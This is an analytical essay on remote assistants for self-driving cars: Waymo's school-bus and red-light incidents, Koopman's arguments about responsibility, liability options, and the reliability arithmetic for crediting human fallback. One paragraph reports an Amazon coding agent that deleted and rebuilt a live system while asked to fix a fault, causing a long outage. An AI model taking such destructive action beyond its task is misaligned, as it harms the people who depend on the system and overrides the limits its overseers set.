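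The argument is still useful because it explains why an operator may have trouble defending themselves. Suppose a supervisor prevents 40 collisions in a year but misses the 41st. If the company counts only collisions, its records will contain one event, in which the supervisor failed. A record of the other 40 would show how often the machine needed human intervention and whether anyone could reasonably have been expected to catch every failure, though it would not excuse a supervisor who was watching television.

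Medsker and Virmani also argue that companies often use a required human check to shield themselves from liability. If the person approves something harmful, the company can point to the approval. For the check to be genuine, they say, the person needs to know what the machine proposes and why, have enough time to judge it, and be able to enforce a refusal. Vasquez could have overridden Uber's car at any moment by braking or steering. But the car did not show her that it was tracking an object it could not classify, and its only alert came too late to use.

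One of Medsker and Virmani's own examples shows how easily this argument can go too far. In December 2025 an Amazon coding agent reportedly deleted and rebuilt a live system after being asked to fix a fault, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have prevented the failure. But even if, as they say, nobody could have stopped the agent once it had started, somebody could have restricted its permissions beforehand. Blame should depend on who had the authority to do that, which may well have been someone other than the engineer.

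## Who answers when a remote assistant gives wrong advice?

Vasquez and McGee could have stopped the cars they were sitting in. A remote assistant has no brake pedal, but can set a stopped car moving by giving a wrong answer. This has happened at least twice with Waymo cars, with no reported injury in either case.

### What happened in Austin?

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

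The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from video. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

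The assistant's answer was wrong, but the NTSB's account does not explain why. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could have been an answer to either. The account also omits what the assistant could see and for how long, so it is unclear whether the assistant saw the stop arms clearly and pressed the wrong button, or made a different mistake because the picture did not show them.

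Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether slow communications had delivered an outdated picture. Neither is likely to explain the wrong advice. The assistant worked in Michigan, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that all its assistants must hold a driver's licence. It also gives a median signal delay for US centres of about 150 milliseconds each way, while the stop arms were out long enough for several cars to go by, though the delay could have been unusually long on that occasion. The office also asked why the car followed the advice, a question that is harder to answer and matters more for a safety case.

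### Did investigators blame human error?

In its preliminary account, the NTSB did not use the words "human error" and wrote that it was still working out the probable cause. Two days after that account was published, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The article contradicts its own headline by reporting that the agency has yet to determine the cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) covered the same findings without naming a cause in its headline.

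The assistant made an error, but calling that error the cause leaves out why the software was unsure about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight, who worded the question, and why a single "No" was enough to move the car. It also leaves out a decision by Waymo's managers in which remote assistants had no say. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the Austin school district had asked the company in November to stop operating while its school buses were running, and Waymo refused.

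Waymo's cars had also been passing school buses because of a software fault. The company described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars were designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and updated every affected car between November 5 and 17.

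The January incident came eight weeks after that update. The car drove on after a remote assistant's answer, so the update may have corrected the original fault without preventing the same violation when an assistant is involved. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA also intends to establish what caused them. It would be useful to know how many involved an assistant, because the NTSB has described an assistant's answer in only one.

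Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to have recorded the violation. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on bystanders happening to see the violations. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB can only recommend changes, whereas an NHTSA investigation can lead to a mandatory recall.

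### What happened at the red light?

In the other known case, from January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light lost control, fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car, but did not hit the car. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* takes these details from a Forbes article, which attributes the explanation to Waymo.

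In its letter to Markey, Waymo wrote that the automation is responsible for all real-time driving tasks and decisions. If so, the automation decided to enter the junction, and the worker's command was only information that it accepted. This is awkward for Waymo because its own explanation of what went wrong cited the command.

If the moped rider's fall counts as harm, the two incidents show that w in the harm-rate formula, the chance that a wrong reply to a harmless request leads to harm, is above zero. Two incidents in many millions of miles do not show that wrong answers are common. Estimating w would require the number of similar questions that assistants answered correctly, which Waymo has not published.

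### Can the car reject a wrong answer?

The companies gave Senator Markey broad assurances. Aurora wrote that its trucks would not accept an unsafe recommendation, and Nuro that its software is designed to override any input that could create a safety risk. May Mobility said its software must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but Waymo's cars acted on such guidance in both Waymo incidents.

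The assurance is believable for one kind of advice, suggestions about which path to take. Suppose an assistant suggests a path around a parked lorry and a cyclist is about to ride into that path. The car can detect the cyclist with its own sensors and wait. Waymo has published a video in which one of its cars does this, and it promises in its letter specifically that the car will refuse unsafe *path* suggestions. Motional gives a similar example, in which an object is in the planned path.

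An answer about what something means is much harder to check. The car in Austin could detect a large vehicle ahead without help, but it requested assistance because it could not determine from its own evidence whether the vehicle was a school bus with its signals on. It could have caught a wrong answer only if it had already been able to determine the right one.

The car's own judgement gives little protection against a wrong answer, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the car is 60% sure from its camera images that a bus's signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active in 600, and assistants wrongly reply "No" in 12 of those. The signals are off in the other 400, and assistants correctly reply "No" in 392. A "No" is wrong in 12 cases out of 404, or about 3%. Software that weighed the evidence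 correctly would conclude after a "No" that the signals were almost certainly off, even in the 12 stops where they were active.

If the car had already put the probability that the signals were active at 99%, assistants would wrongly reply "No" in about 20 of the 1,000 stops and correctly in about 10. A "No" would then be wrong two times in three, so the car should stay where it is. A car that requests advice even when its confidence is high, as Waymo's sometimes do, could therefore reject a bad answer, but this check works best when the car least needs advice.

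The 98% may also be too high. The assistant sees the scene through the car's cameras, so glare or a passing lorry that confuses the software can confuse the person too. People interpret some poor pictures better than software does, which is why the car asks them, but they will make more mistakes on the pictures that prompt requests than on ordinary ones.

Engineers could still make a wrong answer less dangerous without making the software better at recognising buses. Waiting behind a school bus takes a minute or so, while passing one can kill a child, so they could require much stronger evidence before the car moves. If a second assistant also had to reply "No", and the two made their mistakes independently, the share of wrong clearances in the first example would fall from 3% to less than 0.1%. The real improvement would be smaller because both assistants would be looking at the same picture.

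The car can also still brake for people. Waymo wrote in the recall report that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians worked fully while its cars were passing buses. This reduces the danger of a wrong answer, but a child can run out from in front of a bus too late for any car to stop. Braking in time to avoid contact also would not have helped the moped rider, who fell without touching the car.

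### When does a driver become an assistant?

Koopman's *Laundering Accountability* tests the distinction with a thought experiment about a trolley that follows a fixed path along a public road. The trolley needs no steering, so the only driving left is to stop and go at traffic lights. Throughout, Koopman asks who is responsible if a person mistakes a red light for a green one and the trolley hits someone crossing.

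At the start, that person sits in the trolley with an accelerator and a brake pedal but no steering wheel. The person is plainly a driver, and a victim could sue the driver's employer. Koopman then replaces the trolleys with private cars, whose owners install a box that steers along the same path. The owners still work the pedals and are still drivers, although the ride-hailing company's liability may now depend on whether they count as employees or contractors.

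Next he moves the driver to an office with a video feed and realistic controls. If the red light is visible on the screen and the equipment works, the driver has the same responsibility as before. He then replaces the pedals with two touchscreen buttons, "stop" and "go", and pressing "go" still makes the vehicle go.

He adds automation only at this point. The trolley starts to obey the lights by itself, and the person becomes a remote supervisor who watches it and presses a button when it gets a light wrong. The supervisor is still responsible for missing a mistake they should have caught. Engineers then add a prompt for lights the software can't identify with confidence. The software stops the trolley, and the supervisor uses the same two buttons to indicate whether the light is green or red.

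The software eventually becomes so reliable that nobody has to watch between prompts. The staff move to a call centre, and each connects to a trolley only when it sends a prompt. Koopman argues that the person who answers is the driver until the session ends, because the trolley enters the junction when that person presses "go".

After a crash, investigators read the trolley's code and find that the "go" button is one of many inputs to a machine-learning system, not a direct control for the motor. The developers trained that system to respond to the button, so the trolley almost always moves when someone presses it, even though the software nominally makes every driving decision.

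In the last step, the company decides that investors would prefer a fully autonomous trolley. Without changing the vehicle, it renames its staff "remote assistants" and announces that they give advice but do not directly control, steer or drive. It then claims that no person was driving, so neither the assistant nor the company is responsible for a wrong "go", and any problem must be a design defect.

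Koopman concludes that, apart from the company's announcement, no obvious point marks when the person stopped being a driver. He says the steps are not a history of any particular company. They are still a strong argument against the last step, because a new job title cannot change who caused a crash.

They are less convincing as proof that the person in the call centre has the same responsibility as the one with the pedals. Small changes can add up to a large one even if no single step looks decisive. The person with the pedals had to watch the road constantly, could brake at any moment and had seen the junction coming. The person in the call centre has none of these duties or advantages, and has to answer one question from a few seconds of video. It would be fair to hold them to a duty of care for that answer, but not for the rest of the trip.

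The argument also assumes that the trolley nearly always does what the button-presser chooses. If a real car rejected a large share of wrong answers, its assistants would be closer to advisers than to Koopman's button-pressers. Koopman's test is whether the advice has a high probability of changing the vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety. The companies could apply that test by using their records to count how often a car followed a wrong answer.

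### How can responsibility disappear?

Koopman is more worried that nobody will be answerable after some crashes. In the United States, a victim can sue for negligence if a person failed to take reasonable care, and the employer usually has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work. A victim can also bring a product liability claim, which requires proving that the product was defective. Koopman, who is not a lawyer, thinks these claims are slower, more expensive and harder to win against a car company.

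Someone harmed by a remote assistant's bad advice could lose both a negligence claim and a product liability claim. The company can answer the negligence claim by arguing that assistants have no safety role, so the one who replied "No" owed the victim no duty. If the victim brings a product claim, the company can argue that the software worked as designed, since it stopped, asked a sensible question and acted on the reply. Yoshida, in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, reports Koopman's concern that the victim might then find no design flaw to sue over, or fail to prove one that exists.

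Koopman gives an extreme example in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. An untrained, tired teenager in a Central American call centre tells a robotaxi in Oklahoma to proceed, and it kills a pedestrian. Oklahoma law holds the automated driving system responsible for traffic violations, but a computer cannot pay damages or go to prison. The teenager is out of reach and had been told the job had nothing to do with safety. Koopman writes that literally nobody would be responsible.

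That goes too far, because the victim's family could still bring a product claim. They could also argue that the company itself was negligent in choosing, training or supervising its staff, whether or not the teenager was a driver. The realistic danger is that a family with a good claim will give up because pursuing it would cost too much.

This differs from Elish's moral crumple zone, where a person who had little control is blamed. In Koopman's example no one is blamed, and the victim bears the loss instead of the operator. A company can hardly use both defences in the same lawsuit, since one requires the assistant to have had an important duty and the other requires the opposite. But both can follow from a single event. After the Austin incident, a headline blamed a human for an error, while the company described its service as one in which that human had no part in the driving.

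### What can be said for the industry's view?

The companies have good reasons to separate advice from driving. SAE J3016 makes the same distinction, and AVSC's guidance adds that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the driving task. A person who answers one question and moves on to another car has neither the view nor the controls a driver needs. Calling them a driver would encourage courts and newspapers to treat them as one.

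If a passenger tells a driver that the junction is clear and the driver pulls out in front of a motorcycle, most people would hold the driver responsible. Drivers can listen to advice, but they must decide whether to act on it. Aurora similarly compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who give information to human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight throughout, and Waymo's assistants do not follow a car that way.

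The comparison supports the industry's description of the work but does not remove responsibility. A human driver who follows a passenger's bad advice can be fined, sued and banned from driving. If software is the driver, somebody has to answer for it in the same way, so the industry's view is fair to victims only if a company accepts liability when its software acts on bad advice.

The definitions also can't settle what caused a crash. Senator Markey asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Aurora replied that its specialists do not operate the vehicle, and May Mobility replied that its software implements the driving decisions. Both replies address who controls the vehicle rather than whether remote assistance contributed to a crash. Motional answered directly that it had had no such event. Koopman notes that J3016 leaves safety outside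 its scope and that its writers did not have the legal duty of care in mind.

### Which jobs does the two-way split leave out?

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman argues that asking whether someone is a driver is the wrong question. He divides the work into six roles, each of which a person can do on site or remotely:

| Role | What the person has to do |
|---|---|
| Operator | Control at least one part of the motion continuously, such as steering |
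| Supervisor | Watch the automation and step in without a prompt |
| Decider | Answer a specific question or approve a plan when the system asks |
| Responder | Sort out an incident that the system cannot handle, such as the aftermath of a crash |
| Standby | Stay alert and available to take on one of the other roles |
| Maintainer | Keep the equipment fit for use, including cleaning, repairs and checks |

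Operators and supervisors are drivers in the usual sense. Sorting people into drivers and non-drivers puts everyone else in one group, although their mistakes can hurt people in different ways. The assistant in Austin was a decider, whose duty was to answer one question carefully. An investigator could judge that answer against the picture and time the assistant had, without treating the assistant as a driver.

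Responders may have a harder job than deciders because nobody has given them a specific question to answer. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road near a school, causing minor injuries. Land Line reports that a remote assistant in Novi called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Moving a car after it has hit someone can be dangerous, as the Cruise case showed, so whoever gives that instruction has to be sure that nobody is underneath.

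Staff on standby are responsible for being alert when a request arrives, but the company is responsible for how many staff are on duty. During the San Francisco power cut, a worker who answered promptly could still have left cars waiting because there were too many requests. The same applies to a decider whose company allows too little time for each answer. Koopman writes that it is unjust to make a scapegoat of someone whose job made a mistake inevitable.

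The six roles fit the evidence better than his claim elsewhere that an assistant whose advice changes the car's behaviour is, in a very real sense, a remote driver. That label helps rebut the idea that assistants have no safety role, but it also suggests that they should answer for everything a driver does. Under the six roles, assistants can be held responsible for some things, but for much less than a driver.

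### Who should pay?

If a child had run out from in front of the bus in Austin and the Waymo car had hit them, the law could have held several parties responsible.

Koopman would prefer to hold the manufacturer of the automation responsible. Under his proposal, the law would treat the computer as a driver with the same duty of care as a human one, and the manufacturer would be responsible whenever the computer breached that duty. Accepting bad advice would count as the computer's fault. The child's family would need to show that the car had illegally passed a stopped school bus, but would not have to examine its software or find out what the assistant had seen. If the computer could not handle a situation, it would have to hand over full control to a qualified human driver, so that one or the other was always in charge.

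Making the manufacturer pay puts the cost on the party that can do most to prevent the next mistake, since the manufacturer writes the questions and decides how much evidence the car needs before it moves. It also gives the manufacturer no reason to discourage requests for help, because it would pay for a crash whether or not the car had requested help. However, a manufacturer may not employ the assistants. Nuro, for example, supplies its technology to carmakers and transport companies. If one of those companies hired careless staff, the manufacturer could recover its costs through a contract with that company, without involving the family.

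Holding the assistant liable for the wrong reply is less simple than it looks, because an individual could not pay for a serious injury and could not have changed the software that acted on the reply. Koopman says that such a rule would require at least a driving licence, monitoring, an adequate view and adequate control over the car. He strongly advises against it because it would recreate the moral crumple zone. Assistants should keep some personal responsibility, for instance if they turn up drunk and evade the company's checks, but this shouldn't be the family's main route to compensation.

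A third possibility is that the company running the service answers for its remote staff, as employers usually do for their employees. Koopman wants this to apply even if the staff work for a contractor. This rule would encourage companies to train people properly and hire enough of them, but it would not help a family whose case depended on the software. Whether the manufacturer or the operator is held responsible hardly matters for Waymo, because it developed the automation, runs the service and owns the cars covered by the recall. It matters much more when separate companies do those jobs and can blame each other.

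All of these rules depend on knowing who gave which answer. Koopman recommends that states require companies to keep records identifying the person in each remote session, along with proof of their training. He also wants remote staff to work in a specified place, such as the state where the vehicles operate, so that the law can reach them. An in-state requirement would have excluded the assistant in the Austin case, who was in Michigan. Requiring staff to work in the United States would solve most of the problem of reaching a witness or defendant, and would let one centre serve several states.

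The law can also protect the human. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives immunity to a "user-in-charge", someone inside an authorised self-driving vehicle who is in a position to take control but is not driving. If the vehicle runs a red light while driving itself, that person generally commits no offence. They become responsible again if the vehicle has signalled them to take over and the time allowed has run out. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives.

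This immunity would not cover a remote assistant, because a user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle. For journeys without one, the Act provides for a licensed operator. Parliament could keep assistants from becoming a moral crumple zone by extending similar protection to them, with an exception for reckless conduct. An injured child would still need compensation, which Britain handles separately. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured in an accident caused by a vehicle that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The family would not have to wait for the companies to settle whether the software or the assistant was more to blame.

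## When is credit for a human fallback legitimate?

A company may be right to claim safety credit for its assistants' help even if it pays for their mistakes. In the delivery example, the fleet causes 3.8 harmful events per million hours with the assistants, including those caused by their mistakes, and would cause 10 without them. Pedestrians encounter the fleet with its assistants, so a safety case that left them out would misdescribe the actual service.

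### Why count people at all?

Designers cannot foresee everything a machine will encounter, and people are good at improvising. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), on a prototype workstation, argues that remote staff can handle unforeseen situations with "creativity and ingenuity" and so make automated vehicles run more safely and smoothly. This is more a premise of the design than a finding, because the user tests focused on performance, situation awareness and workload, not on whether remote staff prevented harm.

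Better software may not remove the need for a human fallback. In the conference talk *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) defines an edge case for a machine that learns from data as something its training did not sufficiently cover. It need not look strange to a person. His examples include people dressed in yellow, and a stop sign on the side of a school bus, which calls for different behaviour from a stop sign on a post. He considers it infeasible to train a machine on enough of these cases and expects remote assistants to stay.

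Koopman, one of the industry's most persistent critics, concedes in *Laundering Accountability* that needing help with edge cases does not make the technology a failure. Any really useful robot will meet novel situations, he writes, and getting help safely is a feature. Elsewhere he asks whether a robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe in combination. That is the right question for a pedestrian, who is exposed to the mistakes of both. Senator Markey's office, which criticised the companies' secrecy, also says that remote staff play an "important and little-understood role" in safe operation.

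The newsletter Changing Lanes defends Waymo by comparing its remote assistance to air traffic control rather than to remote driving. The comparison supports giving credit for remote assistants more than it supports the idea that they have no safety role, because everyone on board an aircraft relies on controllers to keep other aircraft away, even though controllers never touch its controls.

Ignoring a safeguard that works can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a city has to choose between the delivery robots and a rival model that causes 8 harmful events per million hours but cannot call for help. If the city ignores the staff, it will compare 10 with 8 and choose the rival, which causes more than twice as much harm as the delivery robots do in practice. A rule against all credit would also weaken the incentive to add safeguards, because a company that paid for a second assistant to check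 every question about school buses would get no credit for it in its safety case.

### What has to be true for the credit to hold?

Koopman's talk lists five steps that have to go right before a remote assistant can deal with an edge case. The same steps can serve as conditions a maker has to prove it meets before claiming that its staff will prevent a given share of failures.

The machine first has to recognise that it has a problem, or it won't ask a human for help. This is difficult in edge cases. A car that has learned to halt at stop signs and then drive on could wrongly do the same beside a school bus, without signalling any doubt. The maker can't find such failures by counting the calls for help it received. It also has to test the machine in situations deliberately kept out of the training data and record how many the machine fails to flag.

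The machine has to hold a safe state while it waits for a human reply. Koopman's examples are pausing, pulling to the side of the road, circling in mid-air and cutting power to the motors. The machine must be able to hold that state until the slowest plausible reply arrives, not just the average one. How long it can hold also determines how much the credit matters. If a robot could wait safely forever, a person would save it time but make nobody safer, so there would be nothing to credit. Credit matters when the machine can wait safely only for a limited time, like the delivery robot stuck halfway across a road with the nearest car still far away.

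The request then has to reach a qualified person in time. That takes a working connection, enough staff and a way to put urgent requests first. Waymo says it matches each request to an available agent with the right certification. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and can bring in more of them, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis is the most useful of these measures in a citywide emergency, when every centre may be busy, but the company has to do it before requests pile up.

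That person also needs to see enough to judge. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* lists delay, lost connections and reduced awareness of the surroundings among the problems that remote control introduces. Even when the person can see everything relevant, the way the machine presents its question can lead to poor decisions. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analyse a hypothetical air traffic control system that recommends landing sequences. If its recommendations are repeatedly incomprehensible or take too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore the system or accept its recommendations without understanding them. A remote assistant who approves a robotaxi's proposed paths could also start accepting them without understanding them, and the company's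 log would still show a human approval each time.

A better display can reduce mistakes of this kind. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) gave people monitoring automated vehicles an interface that showed how likely a vehicle was to need their help. A visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions, each of which is a chance to give a wrong instruction to a machine that was in no danger.

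Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the answer. Koopman says the assistant needs the authority to take action or to escalate to someone who has it. The machine also has to be able to do what the assistant wants. Aurora writes that its trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. This is a sensible precaution against bad suggestions, but it means the truck may stay where it is even when the suggestion is correct. A maker therefore has to measure how often the machine carries out good suggestions as well as how often it refuses bad ones.

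The share of rescues that succeed depends on all of these steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delivery robot has detected a dangerous failure while there is still time to help. The call connects 99% of the time, a qualified worker opens it in time in 97% of those cases, the worker judges correctly in 95%, and the robot manages to carry out the answer in 99%. Multiplying the four gives:

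0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.90

That is the 90% rescue rate used for the delivery staff, and it applies only to the 8 failures in 10 that the robot reports in time. Across all failures, the rate is about 72%. Even if the workers never misjudged anything, the rate for failures reported in time would rise only to 95%, because the other steps would still fail sometimes. The maker that claimed 99% based on staff tests had tested only one of the five steps that the claim covered.

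Multiplying the figures also assumes that the steps fail independently, which they would not in a snowstorm like the one described earlier. Listing the ways the whole operation could go wrong is one way to look for failures that coincide. *Risk Assessment for Teleoperations of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* identifies twenty hazard scenarios arising from system failures, human errors and unsafe interactions between people and machines, and ranks them by their effect on safety and the resources needed to deal with them.

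Regulators outside the car industry ask for similar evidence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power, railways and aviation. Participants discussed robots that inspect places such as railway embankments and rooms containing radioactive material. They wanted a safety case to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and to guarantee that operators can intervene when needed. Most operators could not honestly guarantee this, but a maker can report a measured rate of successful intervention and the conditions of the measurement.

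### Which machines can wait for help?

Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a removal van on a quiet street and requests a route around it from a human assistant. This is close to the best case for crediting the human fallback, because the car has detected the problem, it can wait, and the assistant can probably see the van clearly. The car can also check a suggested path with its own sensors. But the car was already fairly safe where it was, so the assistant has mostly saved time. The fallback should get safety credit only for preventing harm that could have come from staying there, such as a rear-end collision or a blocked ambulance.

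The credit would be larger if the car had stopped in a lane of a fast road. Suppose another driver is equally likely to hit it in any minute it stands there. If remote help gets it out of the lane after 2 minutes instead of the 20 a recovery crew would have taken, it removes 90% of that risk. The maker can fairly claim this reduction if it has shown that help arrives within 2 minutes even at busy times, and that moving the car is no more dangerous than leaving it.

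A human fallback should get no credit when a car is about to hit someone. At 30 mph, a car braking hard on a dry road needs roughly 13 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car has to start braking within about half a second. The signal delay that Waymo reports for its American centres would use up 0.3 seconds of that, there and back. The remote assistant would have about a quarter of a second to open the request, understand it and reply, which no training could make possible.

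Walking humanoids are harder to classify because many have no safe state they can hold without power. A factory arm that loses power can usually stop where it is if brakes hold its joints. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its weight to stay upright, so if it loses motor power while carrying a pan of hot water past a child, it may fall on the child. Cutting power to the motors, one of Koopman's examples of a safe hold, could then cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. A remote worker with an emergency stop button would have the same problem.

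Remote help cannot stop a fall either, because a robot whose knees fold reaches the floor in about half a second. A maker can take credit for a remote worker only if the robot can first reach a posture that it can hold, for example by putting down the pan and kneeling. The worker could then look through the robot's cameras and decide what the object on the floor is. But getting down safely takes working motors, a working balance controller and enough charge in the battery. The maker has to design and check those parts without assuming any help from the worker, who can help only after the robot is stable.

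### How do engineers estimate a person's success?

Engineers use *human reliability analysis* to estimate how likely people are to make errors. Its basic quantity is the human error probability, the number of errors observed divided by the number of opportunities to make one. If assistants answer 10,000 questions about traffic lights and get 50 wrong, their error probability for that task is 0.5%, and their success probability is 99.5%.

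A maker often has too few observations to do this directly, especially for emergencies. Analysts then break the job into small tasks, such as noticing an alert or choosing between two buttons, look up an error probability for each in tables compiled from other industries, and adjust it for the circumstances. TESEO, a method from 1980, multiplies five factors: the type of activity, the time available, the operator's characteristics, the operator's emotional state and the ergonomics of the workplace. Doubling any factor doubles the estimated error rate, so the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst scores a worker's stress or the quality of a screen.

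Published probabilities of human error vary widely. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018), which applies them to computer storage, draws on figures from NASA, the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL and the American nuclear regulator. It concludes that these probabilities usually lie between 0.001 and 0.1, and between 0.001 and 0.01 in most safety-critical applications. A maker could cite a respectable source for either end of the wider range, but would predict a hundred times as many mistakes using the top as using the bottom.

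Estimated reliability is lower for remote control of ships. *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach* estimates a reliability of 0.888 for an operator on shore who controls a ship with no crew on board, so the operator would fail about one time in nine. The estimate is less precise than its three decimal places suggest, because the method has to allow for the uncertainty and subjectivity of expert judgements. The figure does not apply to robotaxis, where a remote assistant answers one question instead of controlling the vehicle, but it shows that a careful analysis of a remote job can produce a success rate well below 99%.

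Even when it counts real sessions, a company cannot treat every answered request as a rescue. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told California's regulator that it could not always be certain a car had needed the help it received unless an expert reviewed each stop. A company has to separate the requests where a person changed the outcome from those where the car would have been fine, and measure success only on the first group.

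### What does a published calculation show?

Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024), in *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, apply this kind of analysis to the remote operators of automated vehicles. They found no suitable error rates for the job, so they borrowed figures from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's handbook for nuclear power plants. These figures give an error probability of 0.01 to 0.3 for an operator who has to choose between possible paths or intervene in a manoeuvre, which means the operator would succeed 70% to 99% of the time.

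They then calculate how long a vehicle and its operator can run before something fails. Their example assumes that the vehicle fails every 20 minutes on average and that each failure takes 5 minutes to put right. The operator, with an error probability of 0.3, fails every 60 minutes. This is roughly what one would expect, since three vehicle failures an hour with a 30% chance of error in each produce about one error an hour. They treat the two as a series, in which both have to work for the system to work:

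1 ÷ (1/20 + 1/60 + 5/(20 × 60)) ≈ 14 minutes

The first two terms add the failure rates of the vehicle and the operator, and the third accounts for repair time. The combined system fails every 14 minutes, more often than the vehicle alone. With the lowest error probability, 0.01, the operator would fail about once every 2,000 minutes, and the formula would give almost 20 minutes between system failures. Even a perfect operator could not raise the result above 20 minutes, because the formula counts every vehicle failure as a system failure, whether or not the operator handles it.

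This makes the calculation useful for predicting how smoothly a service will run, but it leaves no way to credit the operator. Credit requires a parallel arrangement, in which the system fails only if both the vehicle and the operator fail. Grabbe and colleagues note that people could then reduce interruptions by intervening before a failure, but say that nobody has provided for this so far. They conclude that the technical system itself needs to be extraordinarily reliable, and that its designers need to carefully define the conditions in which it may drive.

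A rough version of the parallel calculation shows how much the result depends on borrowed error rates. If failures occur every 20 minutes and an operator mishandles 30% of them, one goes unresolved about every 67 minutes, compared with about every 33 hours if the operator mishandles 1%. The remaining risk therefore differs by a factor of 30 between the two ends of the published range. An unresolved failure need not be a crash, and the 20-minute interval is an assumption, not a measurement of any real vehicle. But if a safety case used the 1% figure without tests of its own operators, its result would depend on which published source was chosen.

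Grabbe and colleagues also warn against treating the error probability as constant. It depends on the action, how long it takes and above all on time pressure, and it presumably rises if a fault persists or recurs. Guiding a car past one obstacle is much easier than getting a car with a broken sensor to the next stopping place. Waymo measures both how quickly its assistants handle requests and how often they are correct. Quick answers are useful to a car in traffic, but the company needs to check that pressure to give them does not raise the error rate it relies on.

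The paper also covers how many operators a fleet needs, citing an estimate by the researcher Noah Goodall. He set the sensible standard that the chance of no operator being free should be lower than the chance of an ordinary driver becoming medically incapacitated. Using a queueing model and Waymo's reported rate of one takeover every 17,847 km, he estimated that fewer than 400 remote operators could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers if each request took one to ten minutes.

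This seems far too optimistic given Waymo's later figures. Its fleet drives about 24,000 miles an hour, so at Goodall's rate it would need help about twice an hour, which one person could handle on average. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty. Some of them check whether cars are clean or occupied, and the company needs spare staff for busy periods, but these reasons hardly explain the gap. Takeovers and requests for advice are almost certainly different events, and a staffing plan that used the takeover rate to predict requests for advice would leave vehicles waiting.

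### What if the maker claims no credit?

A company could avoid these estimates by designing the machine so that nobody has to answer. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, "for whatever reason". A truck has to do the same thing whether the connection is broken, the office is empty or a worker has fallen asleep, so Aurora does not need to know how often its staff reply in time. Similarly, Motional says that a car that loses its connection during a session will move to a safe position or stay in one, and Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over.

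This is a much stronger position than relying on a high but untested rescue rate, particularly in a disaster that cuts off many vehicles at once. Koopman agrees that operators have to assure safety even in a communications blackout. This position is also easier to test, because engineers can send trucks through difficult situations on a closed course, answer none of their requests and observe the results.

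But the requirement covers only cases where staff don't answer. As the delivery example showed, enough wrong answers can make a fleet more dangerous than if nobody answered at all. Assuming that staff prevent no harm is therefore not necessarily cautious, because it may also assume that they cause none. Aurora says its trucks would reject bad advice. To prove this, it would have to deliberately give them wrong answers, including about what a sign or signal means, and count how many the trucks obeyed.

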